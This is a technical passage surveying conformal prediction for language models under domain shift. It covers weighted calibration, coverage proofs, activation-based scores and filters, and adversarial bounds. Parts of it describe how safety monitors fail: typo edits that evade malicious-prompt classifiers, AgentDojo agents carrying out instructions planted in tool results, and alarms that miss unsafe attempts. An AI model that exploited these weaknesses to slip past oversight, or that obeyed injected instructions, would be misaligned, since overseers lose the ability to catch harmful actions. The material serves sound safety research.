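*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates a density ratio from embeddings of the prompts rather than from the activations of the model under test. A separate sentence-embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each prompt into 384 numbers. The user needs graded prompts from one domain and a batch of ungraded prompts from another.

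1. Compute the embedding of every prompt in both domains.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two domains apart, and use its odds as the weight $\hat w_i$ of each graded prompt.
3. Choose a weight $\lambda$ to place at infinity. The default is the largest of the $\hat w_i$.
4. Sort the graded prompts by score and add up their shares, $\hat w_i/(\hat w_1+\cdots+\hat w_n+\lambda)$, until the total reaches $1-\alpha$. The score at that point is the limit for the whole batch.

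Lin and colleagues' new idea is the weight $\lambda$, which they call a regularizer. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction uses the new prompt's own ratio as the weight on an infinite score. With hundreds of dimensions, that ratio is often far larger than any test's, so the method returns every possible answer. Lin and colleagues replace the ratio with $\lambda$, which depends only on the calibration data. If the domains are the same and all the weights are 1, their method reduces to split conformal prediction.

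Limiting the new prompt's weight makes the answers more useful but removes the warning that the tests may not cover that kind of prompt. For the rare kind of prompt with a density ratio of 60, 1,000 tests gave a limit at the top of the scale. The tests probably include no prompt of this kind, so the largest weight among them is about 1, and the regularized method gives the rare prompt the same limit as any other. Average coverage is affected less, because the regularized limit can be lower than the ordinary weighted one only when the new prompt's ratio exceeds every test's. With correct ratios and a sufficient summary, average coverage is therefore at least $1-\alpha$ minus the probability that the new prompt's ratio exceeds every test's.

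The method still becomes cautious when a few tests carry most of the weight. Lin and colleagues prove that the share of the weight at infinity lies between $1/(\hat n+1)$ and $1/(\sqrt{\hat n}+1)$, where $\hat n$ is the effective sample size. For the new customer, $\hat n$ is 360 and the share is about 0.5 per cent. Once $\hat n$ falls below 19, the share exceeds 5 per cent, so the limit for a 5 per cent error rate is the top of the scale.

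They tested the method on a version of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, with six answer options per question. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, which gives 272 ordered pairs, and repeated this for 16 open models from nine families. The score was one minus the probability the model gave the correct answer option, and the coverage target was 90 per cent.

With unweighted calibration, every model had pairs whose coverage was well below the target, and for several models more than half of the pairs missed it. The weighted method raised median coverage for all 16 models and left fewer pairs below 90 per cent, but its answer sets were moderately larger. The results were similar with three embedding models and three types of classifier. Setting $\lambda$ below the largest weight left some pairs with too little coverage, while setting it above that weight mostly made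 the sets larger.

Lin and colleagues argue that the method does more than enlarge every set, because it helped most where unweighted calibration had failed worst. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because enlarging every set by running the unweighted method at a stricter error rate would also help most where coverage was low. Coverage already near 100 per cent can hardly rise. Comparing the methods at equal set size would have settled the question, but the only baseline was unweighted calibration at the same error rate.

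The experiment also concerns the questions' correct answers, not the model's behaviour. An outside embedding describes what a prompt is about, so it may give nearly the same vector to two requests for the same dangerous information, even if the model refuses one and answers the other. The tested model's activations may separate the two requests. Lin and colleagues' theorems allow any summary of the input, so a developer could use activations in the same algorithm, but the 272 pairs don't show how well that would work. The closest evidence is from Joshi and colleagues' cell images, where weights computed from the image model's activations removed only about a quarter of the average coverage error.

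### A coverage bound for weights fixed in advance

The usual proof for weighted conformal prediction doesn't hold when $\lambda$ replaces the new prompt's ratio. Lin and colleagues instead build on a theorem from *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) that requires no density ratio and makes no assumption about how the data arose. The theorem is also the natural starting point for kernel weights.

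The user gives each test a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and gives the new input a weight of 1. The shares are $p_i=w_i/(w_1+\cdots+w_n+1)$, and the limit is the weighted quantile with the new input's share at infinity. Let $S$ be the list of all $n+1$ scores, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the same list after test $i$ and the new input have swapped scores. Then

$$P(\text{new score}\le\text{limit})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,d_{TV}\big(S,S^{(i)}\big),$$

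where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. The proof has five steps.

1. Call a position in a list of scores *strange* if its score is above the list's weighted $1-\alpha$ quantile. In any list, the strange positions hold at most a share $\alpha$ of the weight.
2. Pick a position at random, choosing position $i$ with probability $p_i$, and swap its score with the new one.
3. Suppose the new score is above the limit. Then it is also strange in the position it has moved to. The limit treats the new score as infinite, and no test has a larger share than the new input, so the swapped list cannot have a higher quantile than the limit.
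4. The probability that the limit fails is therefore at most the sum over $i$ of $p_i$ times the probability that position $i$ is strange in $S^{(i)}$.
5. If swaps did not change the distribution of the list, this sum would equal the expected weight of the strange positions in $S$, which is at most $\alpha$. Each swap can raise the probability of being strange by at most $d_{TV}(S,S^{(i)})$, which gives the bound.

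For independent data, $d_{TV}(S,S^{(i)})$ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the two scores. Suppose a developer has 500 tests of the current model and 500 of its predecessor, and the two models' score distributions are 0.1 apart. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to $2\times0.1\times0.5$, or 10 percentage points. If each old test has a weight of 0.1 and each new test a weight of 1, the old tests make up about 9 per cent of the total weight, and coverage falls by at most 1.8 points.

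The bound depends only on the scores. Prompts in a new language look nothing like the test prompts, but they cause no loss if their harm grades have the same distribution as those of the tests. If there is no shift, the guarantee is exact for any fixed weights, which is not true of weighted conformal prediction with wrong ratios. However, the loss is measured in percentage points and does not shrink with the error rate, so a loss of 2 points is tolerable at an error rate of 10 per cent but triples an error rate of 1 per cent.

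Barber and colleagues tried similarity weights on the 2020 US presidential election. They used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere, and gave more weight to counties with similar demographics in 2016. The weights raised coverage from 74.3 to 82.0 per cent, against a target of 90. On election night, a user could not have known that coverage was still 8 points below the target.

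### From scores back to embeddings

This bound requires weights that are fixed in advance, but weights computed from prompts depend on the data. Lin and colleagues therefore measure each total variation distance conditional on the weights. Their first theorem has the same form as Barber and colleagues' bound and requires $\lambda$ to be at least as large as every test's weight.

This guarantee is no stronger when the weights come from a correct density ratio. The probability of failure is 10.5 per cent for the new customer's outputs, 1 per cent for A tests and 20 per cent for B tests, so each type of test differs from the new customer by 9.5 percentage points. For pass/fail scores, the swap distance equals this difference, so the theorem guarantees coverage of only about 85.5 per cent at an error rate of 5 per cent. The proof for density ratios guarantees 95 per cent with the same weights,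 because the errors from A tests and B tests cancel out in that proof.

The second theorem assumes that the scores are independent given the embeddings and that each depends only on its own prompt's embedding. The loss of coverage is then at most twice the weighted average distance between the score distributions at the tested embeddings and at the new one. The third theorem adds a *smoothness assumption*, that the distribution of scores changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between embeddings. Together they give

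$$\text{loss of coverage}\ \le\ 2L\times(\text{weighted average distance from the tests to the new prompt}).$$

The third theorem also assumes the sufficiency condition, that prompts with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores in testing and deployment. In the example with B1 and B2, a new B2 prompt is at distance zero from every B test, so a narrow kernel would make the bound on the loss zero, even though those tests fail 20 per cent of the time and the new prompt fails 38 per cent of the time.

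For kernel weights, *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) proves a similar bound by treating all the embeddings as given, which fixes the weights. This step is essential in the earlier example, where the model always answers the stock question harmlessly and its many variations harmfully. All the prompts come from the same traffic, so swapping two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, and the unconditional distances would wrongly imply that kernel weights lose no coverage. Given the embeddings, however, nearly all the weight for a new variation falls on tests of the stock question, whose scores are as far as possible from the variation's, so the bound correctly allows for complete failure.

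Treating the embeddings as given also makes the claim stronger, because it then concerns coverage at one particular embedding. No useful method can guarantee that without further assumptions, so the claim depends on assuming smoothness. Opoku and Banahene state that they do not estimate the smoothness constant and that their bound is "not a computable certificate".

### Decoder states as neighbours

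Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, made an early test of kernel weights on a language model's own activations. Their method predicts a set of possible next tokens at every step of a text. It first runs the model on reference texts and stores, for each token, the hidden state of the decoder (the part of the network that produces the output) and a nonconformity score. The score is the total probability of the tokens that the model ranked at least as high as the correct one. For each new token, the method retrieves the 100 stored states closest to the current one and gives each the weight

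$$w_i=e^{-\text{distance}^2/\tau},$$

where the user chooses $\tau$. The weighted quantile of their scores determines how many tokens to include in the set.

They aimed for 90 per cent coverage and tuned $\tau$ on the calibration data. They tested two translation models, with 400 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and two general language models of similar sizes. The ranges below cover three ways of measuring distance.

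| Task | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 82.5–83.7% | 88.6–88.7% |
| Japanese to English | 84.7–88.2% | 89.0–91.3% |
| Open text | 93.5–94.3% | 95.1–96.9% |

Coverage for translation fell short of the target in 11 of the 12 cases, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Ulmer and colleagues could not raise it by changing $\tau$ without making the sets too large to be useful. Coverage for open text exceeded the target, even though the calibration texts came from Wikipedia and the test texts from other websites. The sets were far smaller than those of an earlier conformal method, which on average included 88 to 99 per cent of the vocabulary. For translation, the new sets contained 16 to 38 per cent.

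Ulmer and colleagues also added random noise to the models' internal vectors to imitate a shift. For open-ended text, the sets grew with the noise and coverage stayed close to the target, whereas nucleus sampling, a standard method that keeps the most probable tokens up to a fixed total probability, lost coverage. The sets grew because noise moves a state away from all the stored ones, which lowers every kernel weight and increases the share at infinity. This growth is useful, but it occurs only when a shift increases the distance to the tests. The sets would not grow for a new prompt that lies close to the tests but makes the model behave differently.

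They admit in a footnote that weights which depend on the data depart from the assumptions of Barber and colleagues' proof. They also say that nobody can feasibly approximate the penalty for the shift, so a user cannot know beforehand whether the loss of coverage will be serious. The method therefore has no stated error rate in practice. The evidence for it consists of coverage measurements, and most of those for translation were below target.

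More recent evidence on kernel weights is not encouraging either. Opoku and Banahene applied them to streams of prompts from three benchmarks, answered by small language models, and compared them with equal weights on the most recent tests. All the methods also adjusted their error rate after each graded output, which keeps the long-run failure rate near its target whatever the weights. The weights could therefore help only by giving tighter limits or fewer failures just after a shift. When the limits were equally tight, the failure rates of the two weightings after a shift differed by at most 0.55 percentage points on average, and the kernel had no consistent advantage. Its only benefit was that the user did not have to choose how many recent tests to include.

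### Why the tests cannot certify smoothness

The smoothness constant $L$ limits how fast the distribution of scores can change anywhere in the space of summaries. If the weighted average distance is 0.1, a constant of 0.1 lowers coverage by at most 2 percentage points, but with a constant of 5 the bound no longer guarantees any coverage.

Tests can give a lower bound on $L$ but not an upper bound. If a developer finds two prompts 0.05 apart, and the model always refuses one and always answers the other harmfully, then $L$ is at least $1/0.05=20$. If the developer finds no such pair, one may still exist among the untested prompts. The developer would also have to run each prompt many times to estimate its distribution of scores.

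Knowing the network's weights does not solve the problem. A developer can use them to calculate a constant for the step from the final layer's output to the next-token probabilities, but a harm grade also depends on hundreds of later tokens and on the grader. Changing one token near the start can turn a refusal into an answer.

The constant is also a worst case over the whole space, so one sharp boundary between refusing and complying makes it huge, even if behaviour changes slowly everywhere else. A developer could assume smoothness only within some region, but would then need a reason to believe the region contains no such boundary.

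Two kinds of check can prove the assumptions wrong. In the first, the developer leaves a whole kind of prompt out of the calibration set, computes the weighted limit from the rest, and sees how often it holds for the prompts left out. Lin and colleagues' test of 272 pairs is a large version of this check, and the pairs that stayed below 90 per cent failed it. Testing on random splits of the data can't replace this check. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's activations to detect malicious prompts. Accuracy exceeded 99 per cent on random splits of 29 datasets, but fell to between 77 and 81 per cent when they tested each dataset with classifiers trained on the others.

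The second check is to grade a random sample of deployed prompts. In the example with B1 and B2, the developer expects 10.5 per cent of outputs to fail. If that rate were correct, 17 or more failures among 100 graded outputs would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. At the true rate of 19.5 per cent, they would occur about three times in four, so the check would catch the mistake that often, even though every diagnostic based on summaries looks fine.

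Neither check can show that the weights are accurate for a kind of prompt it did not include, so a method that passes on sixteen subjects may fail on the seventeenth.

### What typos do to the distances

Distances between activations also change with details that hardly matter. David and colleagues replaced one letter in a prompt with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard and measured the activations of three language models with roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer. At the token with the typo, the activation vector turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but its length stayed about the same. The effect fell below 15 per cent of its original size within about ten tokens.

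The damage therefore depends on where the developer reads the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the final activations of two different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart on average. A typo ten tokens before the end moved the final activations by 4.7 degrees, but replacing the final question mark with a slash moved them by 26.4 degrees, about three quarters of the average gap between different prompts.

With a Gaussian kernel whose width is one fifth of the vector's length, a test with the identical prompt gets a weight of 1. A typo ten tokens from the end reduces that weight to 0.92, while the slash reduces it to 0.07. The slash therefore removes most of the best evidence about the new prompt, so the limit will either rise or depend on less relevant tests.

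Density ratios can instead waste most of the tests. David and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 40 per cent of real user inputs contain typos or grammatical errors. If only 2 per cent of the test prompts do, a classifier that detects the errors will give those tests a weight of 20 and the others about 0.6. The weights are still correct, but they reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 120, even if the errors make no difference to the answers.

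The same movement caused errors in the classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One classifier read only the end of the message. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an average of 3.3 small edits reduced the share of malicious prompts it caught from 97.4 to 85.4 per cent. Averaging the activations over the last 16 tokens cut this loss from 12 percentage points to 0.9. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, and reading the activations at the end of that text, cut it to 0.6. Both methods should also make the distances between summaries more stable, although David and colleagues tested them only for detection.

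Removing the effect of typos altogether would be a mistake. Another language model compared 594 pairs of responses to clean and altered prompts. It rated the two responses as reflecting the same interpretation of the request in 94.6 per cent of pairs, but as substantially the same in only 76.6 per cent. The difference was greatest when every second word contained a typo. Among 294 pairs with harmful requests, the typos turned 15 refusals into compliance and made the model more likely to refuse in 12 other cases. The movement of the activations is mostly noise for a bound on whether the request is harmful, but some of it is relevant to a bound on what the model does. A summary that ignored typos completely would merge requests that the model refuses with requests that it answers, just as the coarse summary merged B1 with B2.

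## Using activations as the score or as a filter on covered inputs

The methods so far use activations to weight each test. A developer can instead weight every test equally and use activations in the nonconformity score, or in a filter that selects which prompts the limit covers.

A score computed from activations, like any other score, gives the promised coverage if the developer fixes it before looking at the calibration set and the new input is exchangeable with the tests. A better score makes the limit tighter, but no score restores the guarantee without exchangeability.

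In the running example, the prediction at an error rate of 1 per cent was "pass or fail" for every prompt, which is useless. Suppose the developer uses other graded prompts to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to estimate the probability that an output will fail. The score is one minus the probability that the probe gave to the actual outcome. With 1,000 tests, the limit is the 991st smallest score, so nine scores can lie above it. If the probe is badly wrong on nine of the 29 failures and the highest remaining score is 0.6, the limit is 0.6. The prediction now includes "fail" only for prompts with an estimated failure probability of at least 0.4, and most prompts get only "pass".

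Suppose the kind of prompt that caused those nine failures becomes ten times as common. The error rate rises from about 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. The probe does not detect the increase, because it assigns these prompts a low probability of failure.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a frozen model computes its activations from the prompt, so they contain no information that the full prompt lacks. A probe is still useful because a simple classifier needs far less data to learn the same thing from activations than from text.

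### Scores from neighbouring activations

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built an early score of this kind for image classifiers. They reasoned that if a network misclassifies an image, one of its layers must have moved the image away from its true class, so their method checks every layer.

1. At each layer, find the 75 training images whose activations are closest to those of the new image.
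2. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the score.
3. Compute the share of calibration images with a score at least as high. This share is the label's p-value.
4. Predict the label with the highest p-value, and report that p-value as the prediction's *credibility*.

A network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. If 290 of them are 7s, the score is 10 for the label 7 and at least 290 for any other label.

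The method hardly changed accuracy on three image datasets. Its credibility scores were below 10 per cent for distorted images and for images of classes missing from the training data, while the network's own probabilities for these images were 20 to 50 per cent.

Searching every layer is expensive in a deep network. Huang, Lala and Jha (2024), in *CONFINE*, use one layer and replace the count with a ratio of distances:

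$$\text{score}(x,y)=\frac{\text{average distance from }x\text{ to its }k\text{ nearest examples with label }y}{\text{average distance from }x\text{ to its }k\text{ nearest examples with another label}}.$$

The distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two activation vectors. If the nearest examples labelled "refuses" are 0.1 away and the nearest labelled "complies" are 0.4 away, the score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for "refuses" and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for "complies". Huang and colleagues report that picking the label with the highest p-value improved on the original classifiers' accuracy by up to 3.6 per cent.

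They chose the layer by trial and found that the one just before the final classification step usually worked best. Vellore and Jha (*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, 2026) applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa, language models that classify text instead of writing it, and found that early and middle layers often did better. A developer therefore has to choose the layer for each model, using data outside the calibration set.

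The neighbours come from a separate reference set, so a developer using this method needs a second collection of graded prompts. Both papers remove examples that the model misclassified from the reference set, which is harmless because it only changes the score. Vellore and Jha warn against doing the same to the calibration set, because that would break exchangeability. In the running example, a developer who dropped the 29 failures before calibrating would predict a pass for every prompt at an error rate of 0.2 per cent, although 2.9 per cent of outputs fail.

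### Predicting the outcome before the model answers

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes to predict Llama-3.1-8B's behavior before the model generated any output. Each probe used as input the activations from layer 18 of 32 at the last token of the prompt.

They used the probes mainly to save computation. On 27 text classification datasets, the model normally wrote an explanation before giving its answer. If the probe was confident about which answer would follow, the system skipped the explanation and returned that answer. This cut computation by 65 per cent on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points.

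Other probes predicted whether the model would decline to answer. Ashok and May told the model to refuse malicious requests and gave it prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of malicious and harmless requests. The probe made confident predictions for more than 83 per cent of these prompts. On two collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, it made confident predictions for more than 44 per cent of one and more than 15 per cent of the other. Over 90 per cent of the confident predictions were right.

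The probes did worse when the model's outputs were long, and they could not predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Ashok and May say the second failure occurs because the prediction requires knowledge the model lacks. A probe may therefore predict refusals well but predict poorly whether a long answer contains a harmful detail.

Ashok and May describe their method as conformal, but they set the confidence threshold differently, choosing the lowest one at which at least 90 per cent of the probe's confident predictions on validation data are right. This rule measures accuracy only on prompts where the probe is confident, whereas conformal coverage is an average over all prompts. It also doesn't account for chance or for the search through many thresholds. When the probes predicted whether an output would follow a required JSON format, as few as 84 per cent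 of confident predictions were right. A developer who wants a guarantee can put the probe's probabilities into an ordinary conformal score, as in the example above, or choose the threshold on half of the data and use the other half to bound the error rate.

### Layer-wise information

*Beyond Surface Statistics* uses a score that measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer at each layer of the model. The score requires neither neighbours nor a trained probe.

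The method samples many answers to a question $x$. Let $y$ be one of these answers, with tokens $y_1,\ldots,y_T$. Applying the model's final output step to the activations of layer $\ell$ gives a probability $p_\ell$ for each token, and the model runs once with the question and once without it ($\varnothing$). The *layer-wise information* is

$$LI(x\to y)=\sum_{\ell}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\ell(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}{p_\ell(y_t\mid y_{<t},\varnothing)},$$

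where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. For a one-token answer, a layer where the question raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5 contributes $\ln 5$, or 1.61. A layer where it lowers the probability from 0.1 to 0.05 contributes −0.69. The sum runs over all layers because evidence for an answer can appear in the middle of the network and fade before the end.

Four more steps turn this into a nonconformity score.

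1. Rescale the values for all sampled answers to the same question, so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. Average the rescaled values over the samples that give the same answer.
3. Average the result with the share of samples that gave that answer. Call this $F$.
4. Use $1-F$ for the correct answer as the score, or infinity if no sample was correct.

If 30 of 50 samples answer B, with an average rescaled value of 0.8, then $F$ is 0.7. If B is correct, the score is 0.3.

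If 272 of 999 calibration questions have infinite scores because none of their sampled answers is correct, no choice of limit can bring the error rate below about 27 per cent. The developer has to draw more samples or accept an error rate at least that high.

The main experiment calibrated on one subject from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each, and tested on another. It compared the new score with an earlier method, SConU-Pro. Averaged over five models, the new score reduced the share of questions whose answer set missed the correct answer from 0.144 to 0.119, and the average set size from 2.17 answers to 1.80. The new score seems to rank answers better, because simply enlarging every set would have reduced misses but not set size. When calibration and test questions came from the same medical exam, the sets were only about 4 per cent smaller.

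*Beyond Surface Statistics* gives no target error rate for the averages across subjects, though it shows results for targets of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Both averages would miss a 10 per cent target but meet a target of 20 or 30 per cent. The paper states that its score does not restore formal validity when the subject changes, and that its claim about such changes is empirical.

The rescaling also prevents the layer-wise part of the score from showing that a question as a whole is unfamiliar, which could matter after a shift. Even if a question adds almost nothing to the probability of any sampled answer, the best of these answers still gets a 1.

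### Conformal p-values for unusual inputs

A filter can reject unfamiliar inputs, so the developer makes a claim only about inputs that resemble the tested ones. The filter needs a measure of unfamiliarity, $u(x)$, that depends only on the input, such as the average distance from a prompt's activation summary to its ten nearest neighbours in a separate reference set.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study how to turn such a measure into a statistical test. In the present notation, the p-value of a new input is

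$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i\le n: u(X_i)\ge u(X_{n+1})\}}{n+1}.$$

If 9 of 999 tested prompts are at least as strange as a new prompt, the new prompt's p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. Calculating it requires no grades. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the tested ones, then for any threshold $t$, the probability that $p$ is at most $t$ is itself at most $t$, by the usual rank argument. A filter that rejects prompts with p-values up to 0.05 therefore rejects at most 5 per cent of prompts from that source on average.

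This average is again over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can lead to more rejections. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, for at least, say, 95 per cent of calibration sets, they are valid at every cutoff at once. With this adjustment, the filter detects fewer outliers.

They also show that some ways of combining p-values raise too many false alarms. Suppose a developer uses Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values, to check whether a day's prompts as a whole differ from the tests. All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so they tend to be too low or too high together. With three times as many new prompts as tests, a check set to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate raises false alarms about 20 per cent of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of ordinary inputs among those flagged, remains valid on average.

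The probability that a prompt is of an ordinary kind depends partly on how common new kinds are, so a p-value is not that probability. Suppose 100 of 10,000 deployed prompts are of a new kind, and the filter rejects 80 of them along with about 5 per cent of the 9,900 ordinary prompts, or 495. Only 14 per cent of the rejected prompts are then of a new kind, although each has a p-value of 0.05 or less.

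A p-value also doesn't measure how likely the model is to fail. A prompt in an unfamiliar language may have a p-value of 0.001 and still get a good answer. In the earlier example of a stock question with many one-off variations, a filter based on nearest neighbours accepts each variation because it lies close to the stock question, but the model answers every variation harmfully.

### Recalibrating on the accepted tests

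Suppose the developer fixes the filter without using the calibration set, and it accepts $m$ of the $n$ tests. The guarantee holds for accepted prompts if the developer recalibrates on those $m$ tests:

$$P\big(S_{n+1}\le S^{\text{acc}}_{(k)}\;\big|\;\text{the filter accepts }X_{n+1}\big)\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad k=\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where $S^{\text{acc}}_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest score among the accepted tests.

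To prove this, we swap any two accepted points, one of which may be the new input. Exchangeability means the swapped data are as likely as the original. The filter applies the same rule to each point, so it still accepts the same positions in the list. Given which positions it accepts, the $m+1$ accepted points are therefore exchangeable, and the usual rank proof applies.

This is calibration for a fixed group, the accepted prompts. Weighted conformal prediction gives the same limit if rejected tests get weight 0 and accepted tests get equal weights.

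Reusing the old limit can fail because the filter changes the mix of prompts. Suppose the B prompts in the running example all concern one narrow topic, so their activations lie close together, while those of the A prompts are scattered. A nearest-neighbour filter might accept all 100 B tests but only 100 of the 900 A tests. With an allowed error rate of 5 per cent, the old calibration predicted a pass for every prompt. Among the 200 accepted tests, 20 B outputs and perhaps one A output failed, so that prediction is wrong for 10.5 per cent of them. Recalibrating on the accepted tests correctly changes the prediction to "pass or fail".

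The filter can also preserve the guarantee under some changes in the traffic. If it rejects every new kind of prompt and the mix of accepted prompts stays the same, the recalibrated limit still holds. If a share $\varepsilon$ of accepted prompts comes from a different distribution, the error rate is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon$. In the example with 10,000 prompts, 20 of the 9,425 accepted prompts are new, which adds about 0.2 percentage points to the limit. However, a developer can measure how often the filter catches new prompts only for the kinds they already have.

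*SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) filters new questions but calibrates on the unfiltered tests. It measures how strange a question is by the entropy of the model's answers, which is high if the model spreads its probability over many answers. In one experiment, the researchers calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on psychology questions with a target error rate of 28 per cent. The answer sets missed the correct answer for 83 per cent of mathematics questions without the filter, and for 15 per cent of those the filter accepted.

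High entropy often accompanies wrong answers, so this filter tends to remove the questions on which the old limit would fail. But it isn't guaranteed to remove enough of them, and some other pairs of subjects still exceeded the target. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced SConU-Pro, which changes the p-value to count only calibration questions whose answer sets were correct. With this change, all pairs met the target.

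SConU-Pro counts fewer questions, which can only lower a p-value, so it can reject more ordinary questions than its stated rate. If the 28 per cent of calibration questions with wrong answer sets also have the highest entropy, a cutoff of 0.05 rejects about a third of ordinary questions. When psychology or biology was the calibration subject, the accepted questions from other subjects had one answer per set and mostly no errors. The filter apparently kept mainly questions that were easy for the model.

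### When the filter depends on the calibration set

The proof above assumes a filter that ignores the calibration set, but a conformal p-value uses that set because it compares the new input with the tests. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) solves the general problem of achieving *selection-conditional coverage*, which means coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ among the inputs that a rule selects, even if the rule depends on the calibration data.

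The method calibrates on a *reference set* of the tests that the selection rule would also have selected if they had been in the new input's place. The rule can be almost anything, as long as it does not depend on the order of the tests.

Suppose a filter based on p-values uses 999 tests, with no ties, and a cutoff of 0.05. It accepts a new prompt if the prompt is not among the 50 strangest of the 1,000 inputs, counting the prompt itself. A test in the new prompt's place would have to meet the same condition. If the prompt is accepted, the 50 strangest inputs are all tests, so the developer drops them and uses the other 949 as the reference set for calibration.

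Rules that use the outcomes are more dangerous. A developer might release an output without review only if its prediction is a plain "pass", and whether it is depends on the test grades. Jin and Ren cite a drug-discovery dataset where the nominal error rate was 1 per cent, yet more than 30 per cent of the compounds predicted "active" were inactive. If only 3 per cent of compounds are predicted "active", for example, a third of those predictions can be wrong while the overall error rate stays at 1 per cent.

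In such cases the reference set depends on the unknown outcome, so Jin and Ren try each possible outcome in turn. For each one, they swap the new input with each test and calibrate on the tests whose swaps lead to the same selection. The prediction set contains the outcomes that pass the comparison with those tests. A developer can avoid the extra work by choosing the filter on separate data, but this leaves fewer tests for calibration.

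### Alarm thresholds on new tasks

An alarm based on a model's activations resembles a filter because it has a cutoff meant to limit how often it stops safe inputs. Gao tested whether such cutoffs keep to that limit on tasks that weren't used to choose them. The four test settings were recognizing high-stakes messages, predicting refusals, and monitoring agents on two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an attacker plants instructions in the results of an agent's tools, and the alarm is meant to predict whether the agent will carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the alarm is meant to predict whether a web agent will fail its task.

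Gao froze each cutoff after calibration, aiming for 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within a limit of 5 or 10 per cent. This requires at least 59 safe calibration cases for the 5 per cent limit and 29 for the 10 per cent limit. The table shows the results for alarms that used only activations.

| Setting | Safe calibration cases | False alarms (5% budget) | Detected (5% budget) | False alarms (10% budget) | Detected (10% budget) |
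|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | no cutoff | – | no cutoff | – |

On AgentDojo, the alarm with a 10 per cent budget went off in 14 of 75 cases with safe attempts. If these cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2 per cent. The agent, software and benchmark were the same, and only the users' tasks were new. An alarm that used text instead of activations did no better, with 15 false alarms.

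Each AgentDojo case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt set off the alarm. An alarm that goes off in 5 per cent of safe attempts would go off at least once in 40 per cent of sets of ten independent safe attempts. A cutoff calibrated on single attempts therefore gives no assurance about a system that retries its tasks.

A monitor can also rank attempts well but still fail to detect unsafe ones. One AgentDojo monitor, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, scored a random unsafe attempt higher than a random safe one about 92 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent budget, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

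Activations helped in two of the settings. Adding them to a text-based monitor with a 5 per cent budget raised detection from 38 to 64 per cent for high-stakes messages and from 61 to 72 per cent for refusals. They did not improve detection on AgentDojo, although 38 unsafe cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

If a filter rejects more prompts than expected, it becomes less useful, but the limit may still hold for the prompts it accepts. The extra rejections also show that the new tasks differ from the tests, and the accepted prompts may differ too.

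## Inputs altered by an attacker within a known limit

Suppose the next prompt comes from the tested traffic, but somebody changes a few characters before the model receives it. The altered prompt is no longer exchangeable with the tests, and even a tiny change can greatly reduce coverage. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) attacked image classifiers whose prediction sets were meant to have 90 per cent coverage. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changes too small for people to notice reduced coverage to 27 per cent. They also proposed the first conformal method with a guarantee against such attacks.

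Let $B_r(x)$ be the set of all versions of input $x$ within distance $r$ of it, including $x$ itself. The *robust guarantee* is

$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(\tilde x)\ \text{for every}\ \tilde x\in B_r(X_{n+1})\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

For images, the distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Gendler and colleagues used a limit of 0.125 on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, a change of this size spread evenly alters each one by about 0.002, roughly half a step on the usual brightness scale of 256 steps.

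Because "for every" is inside the probability, the guarantee holds even if the attacker studies the prompt, the model and the threshold before choosing the alteration. The developer must still know $r$, and the original prompt must be an ordinary draw from the tested source, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who also picks which prompt to alter.

### Raising the threshold

Nearly all the methods bound how far an alteration can move the score and then widen the prediction set accordingly. For example, if any given label's score moves by at most 2 for each unit of distance the input moves, and the attacker can move the input by up to 0.05, the score moves by at most 0.10. If ordinary calibration gives a threshold of 0.40, the developer includes in the set every label with a score up to 0.50.

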